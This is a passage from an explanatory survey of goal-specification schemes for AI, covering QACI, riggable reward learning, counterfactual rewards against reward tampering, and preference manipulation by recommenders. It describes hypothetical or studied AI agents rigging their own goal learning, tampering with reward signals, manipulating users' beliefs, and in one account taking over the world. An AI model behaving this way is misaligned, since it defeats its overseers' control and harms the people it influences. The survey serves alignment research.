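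She could try to write *F* more generally, so that it protects anything that cares about its own future. That would cover merging, but *F* would then have to identify caring in the physical state of a computer. QACI can locate the random data because the designers know every bit of the file, but nobody knows which bits make up a wish. A long enough chain of Cindys might work out a good theory of which physical processes amount to wishes, but they would have to do it without the experiments that people in the actual world ran on real copies between year 0 and year 20. *F* could include instructions for weighing the results of such experiments if Cindy foresaw roughly what kind of results they would be.

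Leake and Persson's mathematics allows a way around this problem, because the inputs to *F* include everything needed to call QACI again. *F* could take a description of merging from the observations, put it into the file on Cindy's computer, and compute what she would have said about it on that same day in year 0. She could then spend a million days on the question if necessary. Leake's original proposal included a version of this, in which a chain of Cindys would judge the possible outcomes of each decision in light of what the AI had observed so far. But Cindy would then learn the missing concept from a text about the actual world, describing events the AI has had twenty years to shape, so the fixed snapshot would no longer keep the AI's influence out.

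Even if Cindy stays uninformed, the AI can affect the facts that her function depends on. Suppose *F* requires the AI to keep running any copy that asks to continue. The AI could comply by making copies that never ask, without changing the rule or deceiving Cindy. This tactic can't affect observations from before the launch, but a function that depends on later facts is vulnerable to it. Cindy could add a clause about how the AI may make copies, and another about anyone who makes them on its behalf, but she has to think of each clause in advance.

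A function is still much better than a ruling. It handles new facts well when they fit concepts its writers had, such as a new disease or a change in the number of copies. For stranger cases, Cindy's best choice may be a cautious function that gives low scores to anything irreversible. The AI would then save the state of all thousand copies before merging them, even if it had no concept of merging. This would allow time to find a better answer, but the function would discourage nearly everything worth doing in a world where little of it can be undone.

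### Accidents, intruders and odd ideas

Most of the other objections to QACI concern what happens during the simulated days. Changing the file changes what Cindy does, and small differences grow, so the hypothetical days won't go exactly as the real one did. On one of them Cindy may go for a walk, be hit by a truck, and never send an answer. She may drop a cup on the keyboard and send a line of nonsense that the AI interprets as mathematics. If each day goes wrong with probability *p*, a chain of *n* days finishes without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of one in a million, a chain of a million days does so only about 37% of the time.

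Leake's remedy is to stop relying on single Cindys as early as possible. Each step could put a thousand slightly different versions of the question to a thousand Cindys, and a program could throw out missing or garbled answers before passing on the rest. Only the first few steps, in which Cindy sets this up, would depend on a small number of people. This is a good answer to accidents involving trucks and coffee cups, because they are unlikely to strike most of the thousand at once.

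It does less against another AI, because the simulated world excludes only the AI that the designers are about to launch, and somebody else might finish a different one during the interval. A critic imagined such a system realising that it was in a simulation, seizing the answer file and writing "make as many paperclips as possible". Leake could only hope that this never happens on any of the simulated days, and conceded that a thousand Cindys who check one another probably wouldn't help, since the AI could manipulate them too. A short interval reduces the danger. Critics thought that six months of work by the whole alignment community would be more likely to succeed than a few hours of one person's time, but it would also give another AI six months to appear.

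Odd ideas could spread through the notes in a similar way. A persuasive but mistaken argument might win over one Cindy, who passes it on to the next in its most convincing form. Leake's only answer was that this seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising. The problem seems more serious than that, because a thousand copies of Cindy share her blind spots. An argument that fools one of them will probably fool most of them, and a vote among them won't expose it. Deliberators with different backgrounds would be a better safeguard, and Leake's version with several users allows for them.

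Another critic doubted that the counterfactual is well defined. Leake replied that the mathematics would always pick out something, though possibly the wrong thing, such as the wrong file or an unintended way of inserting the new question. The critic's concern was that the mathematics could be wrong, which is worse than an AI making poor early guesses about correct mathematics, because an AI can improve its guesses but will keep pursuing a bad definition. The critic wanted the AI to remain uncertain about which kind of counterfactual to use and to be guided by how humans would want it to reason. Leake preferred to get the definition right and saw no need to bring human intentions into that part of the system.

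In Leake's account, while the AI is still working out Cindy's answer, it carefully hacks the internet, takes over the world and turns large uninhabited areas into computers, all to improve its estimate. Leake expects it to be careful because it can guess early on that Cindy would hate for it to cause damage. Participants in the 2012 discussion had coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system that reaches the right values in the end but may do terrible harm first. One of QACI's supporters feared the opposite, that the AI would be so unsure of its goal that it never acted. Either outcome is possible, depending on how good the AI's first guesses are, and the definition of the goal doesn't control that.

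Finally, the simulated Cindys may be people with interests of their own. One critic asked what becomes of them when their day ends, and proposed saving them on disk so that they can live in the good future they helped bring about. Leake agreed, and added that the AI could instead recreate them later by repeating the calculation. Leake also said that, as the user, Leake would probably accept those deaths for a better chance of saving the world. If stopping a copy kills someone, QACI may have to kill millions of people before it produces a verdict on whether an AI may stop such copies.

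### From a formula to a machine

QACI defines a goal but doesn't explain how to give it to an AI. One critic thought this was the hard part, and suspected that a scheme with so many assumptions would have too many weak points for a clever adversary to exploit. Leake would have liked a simpler plan but didn't expect anybody to find one. A more sympathetic reader argued that a goal that led to a good future would be progress even if nobody could yet train an AI to pursue it. Another participant, after long conversations with Leake, came to think the scheme mostly workable.

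Leake and Persson's version leaves open how to combine the scores that different hypotheses about the world produce. They suggest either averaging the scores or using a bargaining method that gives less power to threats. A more serious obstacle is that developers shape AI systems through examples and feedback and have no known way to make a system pursue an exact formula of this kind, so as of late 2026 QACI remains a specification on paper.

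## Learning from the answer people would have given under a default policy

Cindy finishes her answer before the AI starts, but an AI that keeps learning its goal from people while it acts can influence what they tell it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how this can go wrong with an agent that gives equal probability to two views, that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right. Suppose it already knows they would say cake. If it asks, it will bake a cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it still gives a probability of ½ to deaths being good, so it causes three of them for an expected score of ½ × 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore avoids asking. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have gone to great lengths to get somebody to confirm that baking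 them was right.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) gave general definitions of this problem. As a remedy, they proposed that the AI aim for whatever it would have learned from people if it had followed a *default policy*, a fixed way of acting that designers choose in advance.

### A child who chooses whom to ask

Their main example is a child who asks a parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent recommends. Banking is easier to do well in, so a child with the banker's reward function, *R*_B, gets a reward of 10, while a child with the doctor's, *R*_D, gets 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

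The child asks the mother because her answer leads to a reward of 10 and the father's leads to 1. Which parent gives better advice doesn't affect the choice. By choosing whom to ask, the child has chosen its own goal. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent can steer, on average, which reward function it ends up with.

Riggable learning can also be wasteful. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up in. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But a child already set on either banking or medicine would have kept the point by not asking. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. They also prove that any riggable process leads to such choices under some relabelling of its reward functions.

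To put this in symbols, let a history *h* be the complete record of what the agent does and observes, and let *ρ*(*R* | *h*) be the probability that the learning process settles on *R* after *h*. The average reward function after *h* is then

*e*(*h*) = Σ_R *ρ*(*R* | *h*) *R*

A policy *π* is a rule for choosing actions. The process is *unriggable* if

Σₕ *P*(*h* | *π*) *e*(*h*)

is the same for every policy *π*, both at the start and from any later point. The child's process fails this test because asking the mother gives *R*_B and asking the father gives *R*_D.

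If the child doesn't know what either parent will say, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process passes, because the average is ½*R*_B + ½*R*_D whichever parent the child asks. But the child still has some power. If the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career, although the child can't tell in advance which way.

This remaining power can do real damage. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and wants to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it tries to lose, without changing which side it will play. It has an even chance of wanting white to win whether or not it reverses the goal, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the goal, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

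*Uninfluenceable* learning rules this out. The reward function must depend only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot choose, so that the agent's experience can only reveal which reward function is right. Write *μ* for an environment, which specifies how the world, parents included, would respond to anything the agent might do. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule *η* such that

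*ρ*(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ *η*(*R* | *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*)

The agent's actions affect how much it learns about *μ*, but they do not appear in *η*. If the child knows that its parents always agree, its learning is uninfluenceable, and asking either parent reveals the same fact.

No such rule exists when all four combinations are possible. In one of these environments, the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of *R*_B but can't rule out this environment, so *η* would have to assign banking to it. A child who hears "doctor" from the father can't rule it out either, so *η* would also have to assign medicine to it.

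Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds on average if we allow enough possible environments, but it may require strange reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's.

### Fixing the answer in advance

Armstrong and colleagues can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They pick a default policy *π*₀ and work out, for each environment, what the agent would have learned by following it:

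*η*₀(*R* | *μ*) = Σₕ *P*(*h* | *π*₀, *μ*) *ρ*(*R* | *h*)

The right-hand side contains the default policy and the environment but none of the agent's actual choices. Suppose an AI's goal is whatever somebody will write in a certain envelope within the next hour. The AI can then write the message itself. But if the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the AI on, forging a message doesn't help it.

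In the parents example, suppose the default policy is to ask the mother. The child's goal is then banking, whether or not it asks anyone. If the default policy is to ask the father, the goal is medicine, and the child can no longer change that by asking the mother. Whoever wrote the default policy now chooses the goal instead of the child, and the mathematics doesn't determine which parent they should pick. They also have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely, a problem that Armstrong and colleagues leave aside.

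Doing nothing would be a useless default because the AI wouldn't ask the question, so nobody would answer it. The verdict therefore comes from a world where the AI exists but follows a fixed policy. The AI's wording may still influence the mother a little, but the AI can't adjust it to steer her answer.

The default policy can even be a bad way to behave. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot at a concert whose job is to give wristbands to adults at the door and later sell drinks. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. It also loses a point whenever it asks for identification or a human catches it making a mistake, but humans check only 1% of the customers. The robot gives everybody a wristband so it can sell more drinks.

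Armstrong and O'Rourke instead reward the robot for serving people who *would* have had a wristband if it had asked everyone for identification. Asking everyone would score −1 per customer on average, but the robot never has to do it, because the policy only defines who should get a drink. The robot now gives wristbands and drinks to people it classifies as adults by how old they look.

### Four tests in a small grid

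Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent in a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of the start and the mother is two squares east. A pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, is one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one square south. Each turn reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall. The standard agent gives the two careers equal weight until it asks a parent. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so its goal is always the career she would name.

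They trained both agents by trial and error, 1,000 times for each of four beliefs about the parents. The scores below use the mother's answer as the correct goal.

| What the agent believes | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
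| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows the advice: 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows the advice: 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but on an unknown answer | Asks the father and follows the advice: 5.2 | Does the same: 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent knows this and avoids asking them. By its own estimate it scores 4.9, because its uncertain goal still gives half its weight to money. When the mother will say "banker", the agent wastes four turns getting an answer it already knows, because only the visit can change its goal. When it knows nothing about the answers, it asks the father because he is closer.

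The comparison favors the counterfactual agent, because the agent is scored against the mother's answer, which is also its goal. An experimenter who trusted the father would have got different scores. The experiments demonstrate the standard agent's faults well, but they don't test whether an AI could predict what a real person would have said.

### Rocks, diamonds and the price of the counterfactual

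*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines a similar method, called a counterfactual reward function. It addresses reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. In the paper's example, an agent should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area, but its reward function starts with the signs reversed. Visiting the user corrects the function. The agent can also flip the signs itself by standing on certain squares. A standard agent uses these squares to make both rocks and diamonds count as +1 and collects everything.

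The counterfactual agent has a safe policy of going to the user and staying there. It predicts that under this policy the user would have made the function reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. In general, it scores a plan by

Σᵢ *R*(*S*ᵢ; Θ̃ᵢ)

where *S*ᵢ is the state of the actual world at time *i*, and Θ̃ᵢ specifies the reward function that people would have installed by then under the safe policy. This has the same form as *J*₀(*w*ₐ), with actual events on one side and a standard from another history on the other.

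The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to change something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. In the counterfactual design, every such chain through the installed reward function also passes through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only possible reason to affect that function is to learn more about its counterfactual version.

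This result assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function and decide whether to cooperate, the agent may want to change it to impress them. *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms*, a forum post, finds that the two papers' models largely translate into each other, though Everitt and colleagues separate evidence about the goal from the rest of the environment.

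Everitt and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. An agent seeking information might interrogate the user by force. The method can require a lot of computation, and it works only if people update reward functions by stable processes that the agent can learn about in the actual world and apply to the counterfactual one. The agent may also ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy. However, the agent can plan for future changes to its goal without resisting them. Designers also don't have to specify how people's feedback relates to what they want, because the agent only has to predict what people would have done.

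The method keeps the AI from influencing the choice of reward function, but it doesn't necessarily protect people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post that introduced the 2020 paper, gives the example of a reward function that measures how much the AI's teacher smiles. Even if the AI cannot influence the choice of this function, it still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The commenter favours making the agent indifferent to selected parts of the world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how to do this by editing the model that the agent plans with. Removing every reward from that model would guarantee indifference but make the agent useless.

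Later researchers have drawn on this work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Everitt and colleagues for the conditions, including counterfactual evaluation, that remove an agent's incentive to tamper. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) develops a framework from the same family of causal models.

The problem has also become more practical. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that a better description of the task won't stop an agent that can alter its own reward signal from doing so, so designers must keep the signal out of its control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model, which developers use to train assistants to give responses people like. The model sometimes scored responses that could disempower users above available alternatives, possibly because people favour such responses in the short term.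 A default policy would keep an AI from encouraging that preference, but it wouldn't remove the preference if people already had it. Kanwal and Tran would instead use people's higher-level preferences to limit which policies the AI may follow.

### When medicine disappears

Neither paper contains the following variant of the parents example. The default policy is to ask the mother in year 0. She would have said "doctor" because hospitals were short of staff and she wanted her child to have secure work. In year 5, machines take over diagnosis, surgery and nursing, the medical schools close, and medicine disappears as a career.

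The child's goal is still to become a doctor, because the rule *η*₀ depends on the environment and on what would have happened under the default policy. Under that policy, the mother answered five years before the schools closed. In the grid, closing the schools is like removing the stethoscope. A counterfactual agent with the doctor's reward function then has nothing to gain, so it ends the episode as quickly as possible to stop losing 0.1 a turn. The quickest exit is the money, one step north, so the agent takes the banker's prize by accident. If the stethoscope remained after the last hospital had closed, the agent would collect it and count this as a success.

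The agent can still learn more about the old answer. Suppose it was 70% sure that the mother would have said "doctor", and then finds a diary that makes it 99% sure. In the formula, the diary changes *P*(*μ* | *h*) but not *η*₀. The agent is now more confident about an answer the mother would have given without knowing that medicine would disappear. To find out what she would have said if she had known, the agent would have to imagine a change in her knowledge, but the method changes only the agent's policy.

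The real mother can see the closed schools, and in year 5 she says "banker". The agent may treat this as evidence about what she would have said in year 0, but it has no reason to obey her. Everitt and colleagues warned of this drawback, and Armstrong and O'Rourke had already said that the method is no use if people want control in the actual world.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this method with an agent that plans as if nobody will ever change its learning process. Such an agent has no reason to prevent or cause a change, so the mother could switch it to following her current instructions. This would rescue the child, but she would be giving those instructions after living with the AI for five years. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. The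 mother could have given a broader goal in year 0, such as secure work of any kind, but like Cindy's function, it would only cover changes that fit her concepts.

The designers could also have the default policy wait and ask in year 6. This works if other companies' machines would have replaced doctors anyway, because the mother in the default history would then know about it. (Preferences that keep developing without the AI raise other problems.) But if this AI's own work ended medicine as a profession, hospitals in the default history are still hiring in year 6, and she still says "doctor". The default policy could have the AI read her the employment news before asking. The AI's actual choices couldn't slant that news, but it would describe the default history, where there are plenty of vacancies for doctors.

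## Preferences as they would have developed without the AI

Both the job market and the mother's preferences develop in the default history. By year 6, she has had six more years of ordinary life and may have come to care less about secure work and more about whether her child is happy. Nobody manipulated her into this. Her opinion is less likely to be out of date than one the designers froze in year 0, but she has changed in response to a different world from the one her child lives in.

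*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a framework for working out what an AI would do under the frozen judge and the developing one. Its first example is Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. If the AI aims to satisfy the later Alice, it can soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. She will then be truly satisfied, although the earlier Alice might be horrified.

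### A reward function that changes

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person rates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world.

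Each of these reward functions can score every event, including those that occur while the person is in another cognitive state. For example, Alice in her health-conscious phase has a view about what the AI should do on the day she wants a burger. Designers still have to decide in which state the person's view counts, and they do so by choosing an objective.

Let *x*ₜ be what happens at step *t*, θₜ the person's actual cognitive state at that step, and *π*₀ the default policy of doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. These three matter most here:

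Real-time reward: Σₜ *R*(*x*ₜ; θₜ)

Initial reward: Σₜ *R*(*x*ₜ; θ₀)

Natural shifts reward: Σₜ Σ_θ *P*(θₜ = θ | *π*₀) *R*(*x*ₜ; θ)

Under real-time reward, the person scores each step while living through it, after any influence the AI has had by then. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period come close to this, because users click according to their tastes at the time. Initial reward scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start. Natural shifts reward uses the preferences the person might have developed without the AI, and weights each version of the person by the chance that they would have become that version by step *t*. Like *J*₀(*w*ₐ), it applies a standard from the AI-free world to events in the actual world.

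### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. It can also do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob starts in that state, and his two versions give these scores to a single step:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

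With real-time reward, the AI loses 100 points at the first step because natural Bob is still watching. Influenced Bob then gives it 100 points for each later step. Over *H* steps, showing conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1) points, while doing nothing earns 10*H*. With two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the AI leaves Bob alone. With three steps, they are 100 and 30, and with ten, they are 800 and 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

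If natural Bob had objected more strongly, scoring the first step at −10,000, the AI would have needed more than a hundred steps to make up the loss. But influenced Bob could raise his own scores in return, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two could go on outbidding each other forever.

In another of their examples, both versions of the person would rather be left alone. One gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, and the other gives 25 and 20. Yet over ten steps, an AI with real-time reward can earn 185 points by influencing the person until the last step, against 50 for leaving the person alone throughout. The extra points come from turning the person into somebody who scores both options higher.

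Natural shifts reward removes this incentive. Without the AI, Bob would have stayed in his natural state, so *P*(θₜ = influenced | *π*₀) is zero at every step and influenced Bob's scores drop out of the sum. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 100 and showing conspiracy theories earns −1,000. Initial reward gives the same totals because Bob starts in his natural state.

### Lock-in

The results differ if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives. With initial reward, the AI evaluates every step by Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist, so it keeps showing him conspiracy content. If Bob later lost interest by chance, the AI would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the AI on Bob's latest opinions may not help, because if Bob is locked in, he will ask for more of the same.

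With natural shifts reward, Bob the conspiracy theorist scores only the first step. If the AI had done nothing, he would have been back in his natural state by the second step, so Bob in that state scores the rest. The AI shows Bob conspiracy theories once more, for 100 points, and then stops.

This depends on keeping the snapshot fixed. Suppose the AI instead replans at every step and starts the counterfactual from Bob's present condition. Its first plan is to show the material once and then stop. Bob is still a conspiracy theorist afterward, so the next plan also starts with a conspiracy theorist, and the AI shows the material again. Each plan includes only one more showing, but Bob never stops being a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues include this result in their table of policies for AIs that replan this way.

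Bob may also stay locked in without any replanning. If all his friends were conspiracy theorists, he might have remained one in the AI-free world, and the natural shifts reward would then lead the AI to feed him conspiracy theories indefinitely. More generally, people lose any improvement in their outlook that only the AI could bring about. This loss is serious for patients of a therapy chatbot, who use it because they want to change.

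Another of the paper's examples makes the difficulty worse. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana gives 10 points for being left alone and −100 for a nudge. Once she has some energy, she gives −100 for being left alone and 100 for a nudge, even for times when she is tired. These numbers are the same as Bob's, so an AI that follows natural shifts reward leaves her on the couch.

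Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. A fuller description of how each change comes about might distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information in practice, and also note that Diana may have good reason not to want anyone bothering her.

### Derek, who wanted to be a poet

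Derek's story comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The Derek in the story has the ambition, above all others, to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He doesn't pursue it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. He would then dislike life as a poet and score it at −10 a step. Suppose, for illustration, that the ambitious Derek would give 10 points to each step as a poet and 0 to each step of his present life, though the argument only needs him to score the poet's life higher.

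Under natural shifts reward, an ambitious Derek scores every step, because without the AI he would never become a poet or lose his ambition. Over 20 steps, encouraging him earns 200 and doing nothing earns 0, so the AI persuades him to become a poet and remain one. Under real-time reward, Derek scores each step as he lives it. He is ambitious for the first step but not for the rest, so the same 20 steps would total 10 − 190 = −180, and the AI would leave him alone.

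The sum omits the unhappy poet's scores because he has probability zero in the AI-free world. It omits influenced Bob's scores for the same reason, so the formula does not distinguish being misled from being disappointed.

More information wouldn't necessarily help, because the ambitious Derek never becomes the person who has to live with his decision. Lonnie-Plus gave good advice after learning about the dehydration, but this Derek already wants to be a poet at the cost of his happiness, so he could read a full account of his future misery and still tell the AI to go ahead.

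Some readers will side with the ambitious Derek, since people choose hard vocations for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues call the outcome undesirable but say such labels are judgments that others may reject. Their view is easier to accept late in the story. By step 15, Derek has been a poet for most of that time and hates it, but the AI is pushing him based on the preferences of a Derek who has never tried it.

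Scoring the whole period by Derek's view at the end works no better. The best policy would then be to keep him a poet until the last step and stop, after which his ambition returns and he looks back on those years with approval.

In a more ordinary example, users enjoy clickbait at first, but it erodes their trust and they come to enjoy the recommendations less. Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as the AI doing nothing, so users in the default history never become disillusioned. Under natural shifts reward, these users score every piece of clickbait as if it were their first, so the AI keeps serving it. An AI that uses real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will predict the fall in enjoyment and serve ordinary news until the final step.

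The AI's influence produced both Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories and these users' disillusionment. If designers exclude the effects of this influence to keep out Bob's enthusiasm, they also exclude the users' complaints, which the AI should take into account.

### Cautious alternatives

Carroll and colleagues propose two stricter objectives. *Constrained real-time reward* allows only policies under which the person's cognitive state would develop exactly as it would have without the AI. Among these, the AI picks the one that the person would score highest along the way. The person judging and the person affected then have the same cognitive state, so Derek's problem can't arise. But the AI can't show Bob any conspiracy theories or give Derek any encouragement that would change his mind. The paper lists the best policies for five examples, and under this objective the AI does nothing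 in all five.

The other proposal allows influence when every version of the person would accept it. A policy *π* is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(*π*) ≥ EU_θ(*π*₀) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the total score that the version with cognitive state θ expects to give. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that nobody could improve for one version without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call the full objective ParetoUD. It never adds one version's scores to another's, so a version can't gain power by using bigger numbers.

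Taylor, for instance, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may talk Taylor into either career. It may not influence Bob, because natural Bob values each step of conspiracy theories 110 points below doing nothing, however much influenced Bob enjoys it. The unhappy poet similarly vetoes any encouragement of Derek. ParetoUD permits only inaction in four of the same five examples.

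The fifth is a man who drinks one unit of water a day, would like to drink two, and scores his situation at −1. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he wants three, and since he always falls one short of his target, he then drinks two. The policy passes because all versions of him think two units are better than one. The anxious man approves of it because he would score drinking one unit even lower than the −5 he gives to drinking two. But by his own scores, he was better off before the AI made him anxious.

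No version of the person can score the change from one version to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people express preferences about such changes directly. They also suggest that if doing nothing is the only policy that passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### Estimating how people would have changed

Using natural shifts reward requires knowing how people would have changed without the AI. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate this for users of a recommender system. Ideally, they would have studied people who could take in all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Since no such people exist, they asked how tastes would change under a recommender that picks items at random.

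They trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. At each step, the network estimates a user's current preferences, and an assumed rule turns these into probabilities of choosing each item. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the real choices. To predict the effect of a recommender that nobody has deployed, they have it pick items for a simulated user, add the simulated choice to the user's record, and repeat.

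Researchers can't observe a real person's preferences directly to check the estimates, so the experiments used simulated users too. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130°. Users' tastes shifted towards those they expected to be easiest to satisfy. The researchers made users more predictable around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could do better by shifting their tastes there. The data consisted of 10,000 histories of ten steps each, and the researchers used three quarters of them for training.

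The network estimated preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true rules by which they changed. It also gave a good estimate of how the tastes of 1,000 users would drift under random recommendations. These tastes drifted in one direction and stayed fairly spread out, whereas a recommender that maximised long-term engagement pushed tastes in the opposite direction and concentrated them in one spot.

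The researchers then trained a recommender to maximise a sum of three scores, which rate the chosen items by users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. This gives equal weight to the judges in the three objectives above. In the comparison below, both recommenders plan for the long term and train directly on the simulated users:

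| Preferences used for the score | Engagement only | All three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary recommender's items had zero or slightly negative value when judged by the tastes users started with or by the tastes they would otherwise have developed. The new recommender did far better on both measures but got about 30% less engagement. Its high total across these measures is expected, since its training rewarded that total. The experiment shows that designers can make this trade, but not that the drift in tastes under random recommendations is a good standard.

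In practice, designers would have to train and evaluate a recommender with the estimated preferences. When the researchers did this, the new, safer recommender still scored higher than the engagement-only one. But the network's estimated sum for the engagement-only recommender was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the safer recommender was much more accurate, at 15.15 against a true figure of 15.52. Overestimating the more manipulative system is more dangerous than underestimating it, even if the ranking stays the same.

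Real people would also be harder to predict. Carroll and colleagues note that people's tastes change with their beliefs about the world, while the simulated users' tastes depended only on what content they expected to see. The researchers also chose a setting in which manipulation benefits the recommender, which may not be true of every real recommender.

### Blocking selected causal paths

A designer may want to protect one part of a person's mind without asking what the whole person would have become. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs may be an example, since few people would trust an AI company to decide which beliefs to reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore try to remove any reason the AI has for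 changing them.

Their method separates the routes by which an action affects the reward. When a news recommender shows someone an article, it may earn a click now. It may also change the reader's tastes and earn more clicks later. To block the route through tastes, the designers calculate the reward as if the reader's tastes had developed under a default action, while everything else follows from the action the AI is considering. If *a* is that action, *ā* the default and *Z* the delicate part of the world, the AI maximises

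*U*(*a*, *Z*_*ā*).

Because *Z*_*ā* doesn't depend on *a*, the AI gains nothing by changing *Z*. The default-policy construction is a special case where the delicate part is the reward function.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10 points. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing them then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path for 1 point.

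The agent still takes the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then uses the short path, which raises its average reward from 1 to 1.43. They think this flexibility is usually desirable, since the person is in the river anyway. But the agent recalculates from the present state of the world, as the replanning AI did with Bob, so it takes its own past influence as given.

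Designers can fill in *Z*_*ā* by simulating a policy they trust, by using a rule for how *Z* usually changes, or by holding *Z* at its present value. Checking the result is harder, because experiments generally can't measure the effect along a chosen set of paths once effects extend over several steps. To observe it directly, we would need a reader whose tastes had developed under one sequence of articles while everything else in their life followed from another. Designers therefore have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

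An AI can still influence someone after its reason to do so is removed. An AI that wants Derek to write poetry has no interest in making him miserable, but he becomes miserable anyway. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it.

They tested the method in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Blocking the path through users' tastes slowed but did not stop the drift in those tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. If real people also come to like what they see, this is a problem for the 2022 estimates by Carroll and colleagues, which use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender.

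In their 2026 paper, Kanwal and Tran build on the dynamic-reward framework and conclude that alignment has no definite target until somebody decides which of a person's changing preferences count. They point out that common training methods already favour some preferences over others. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences people had when they gave the demonstrations, while training on human feedback favours judgments made after people have interacted with the system. Recommenders favour momentary engagement. Designers who use one of these methods are therefore choosing which preferences to favour, even if they never consider the question.

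The higher-level preferences used to limit an AI could include Derek's views about how far it may push him. Derek could then say in advance whether the AI should keep encouraging him if he comes to hate poetry. But the ambitious Derek and the unhappy poet might disagree about that too, and the designers would again have to choose between them.

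## Language models that stand in for people of another time or world

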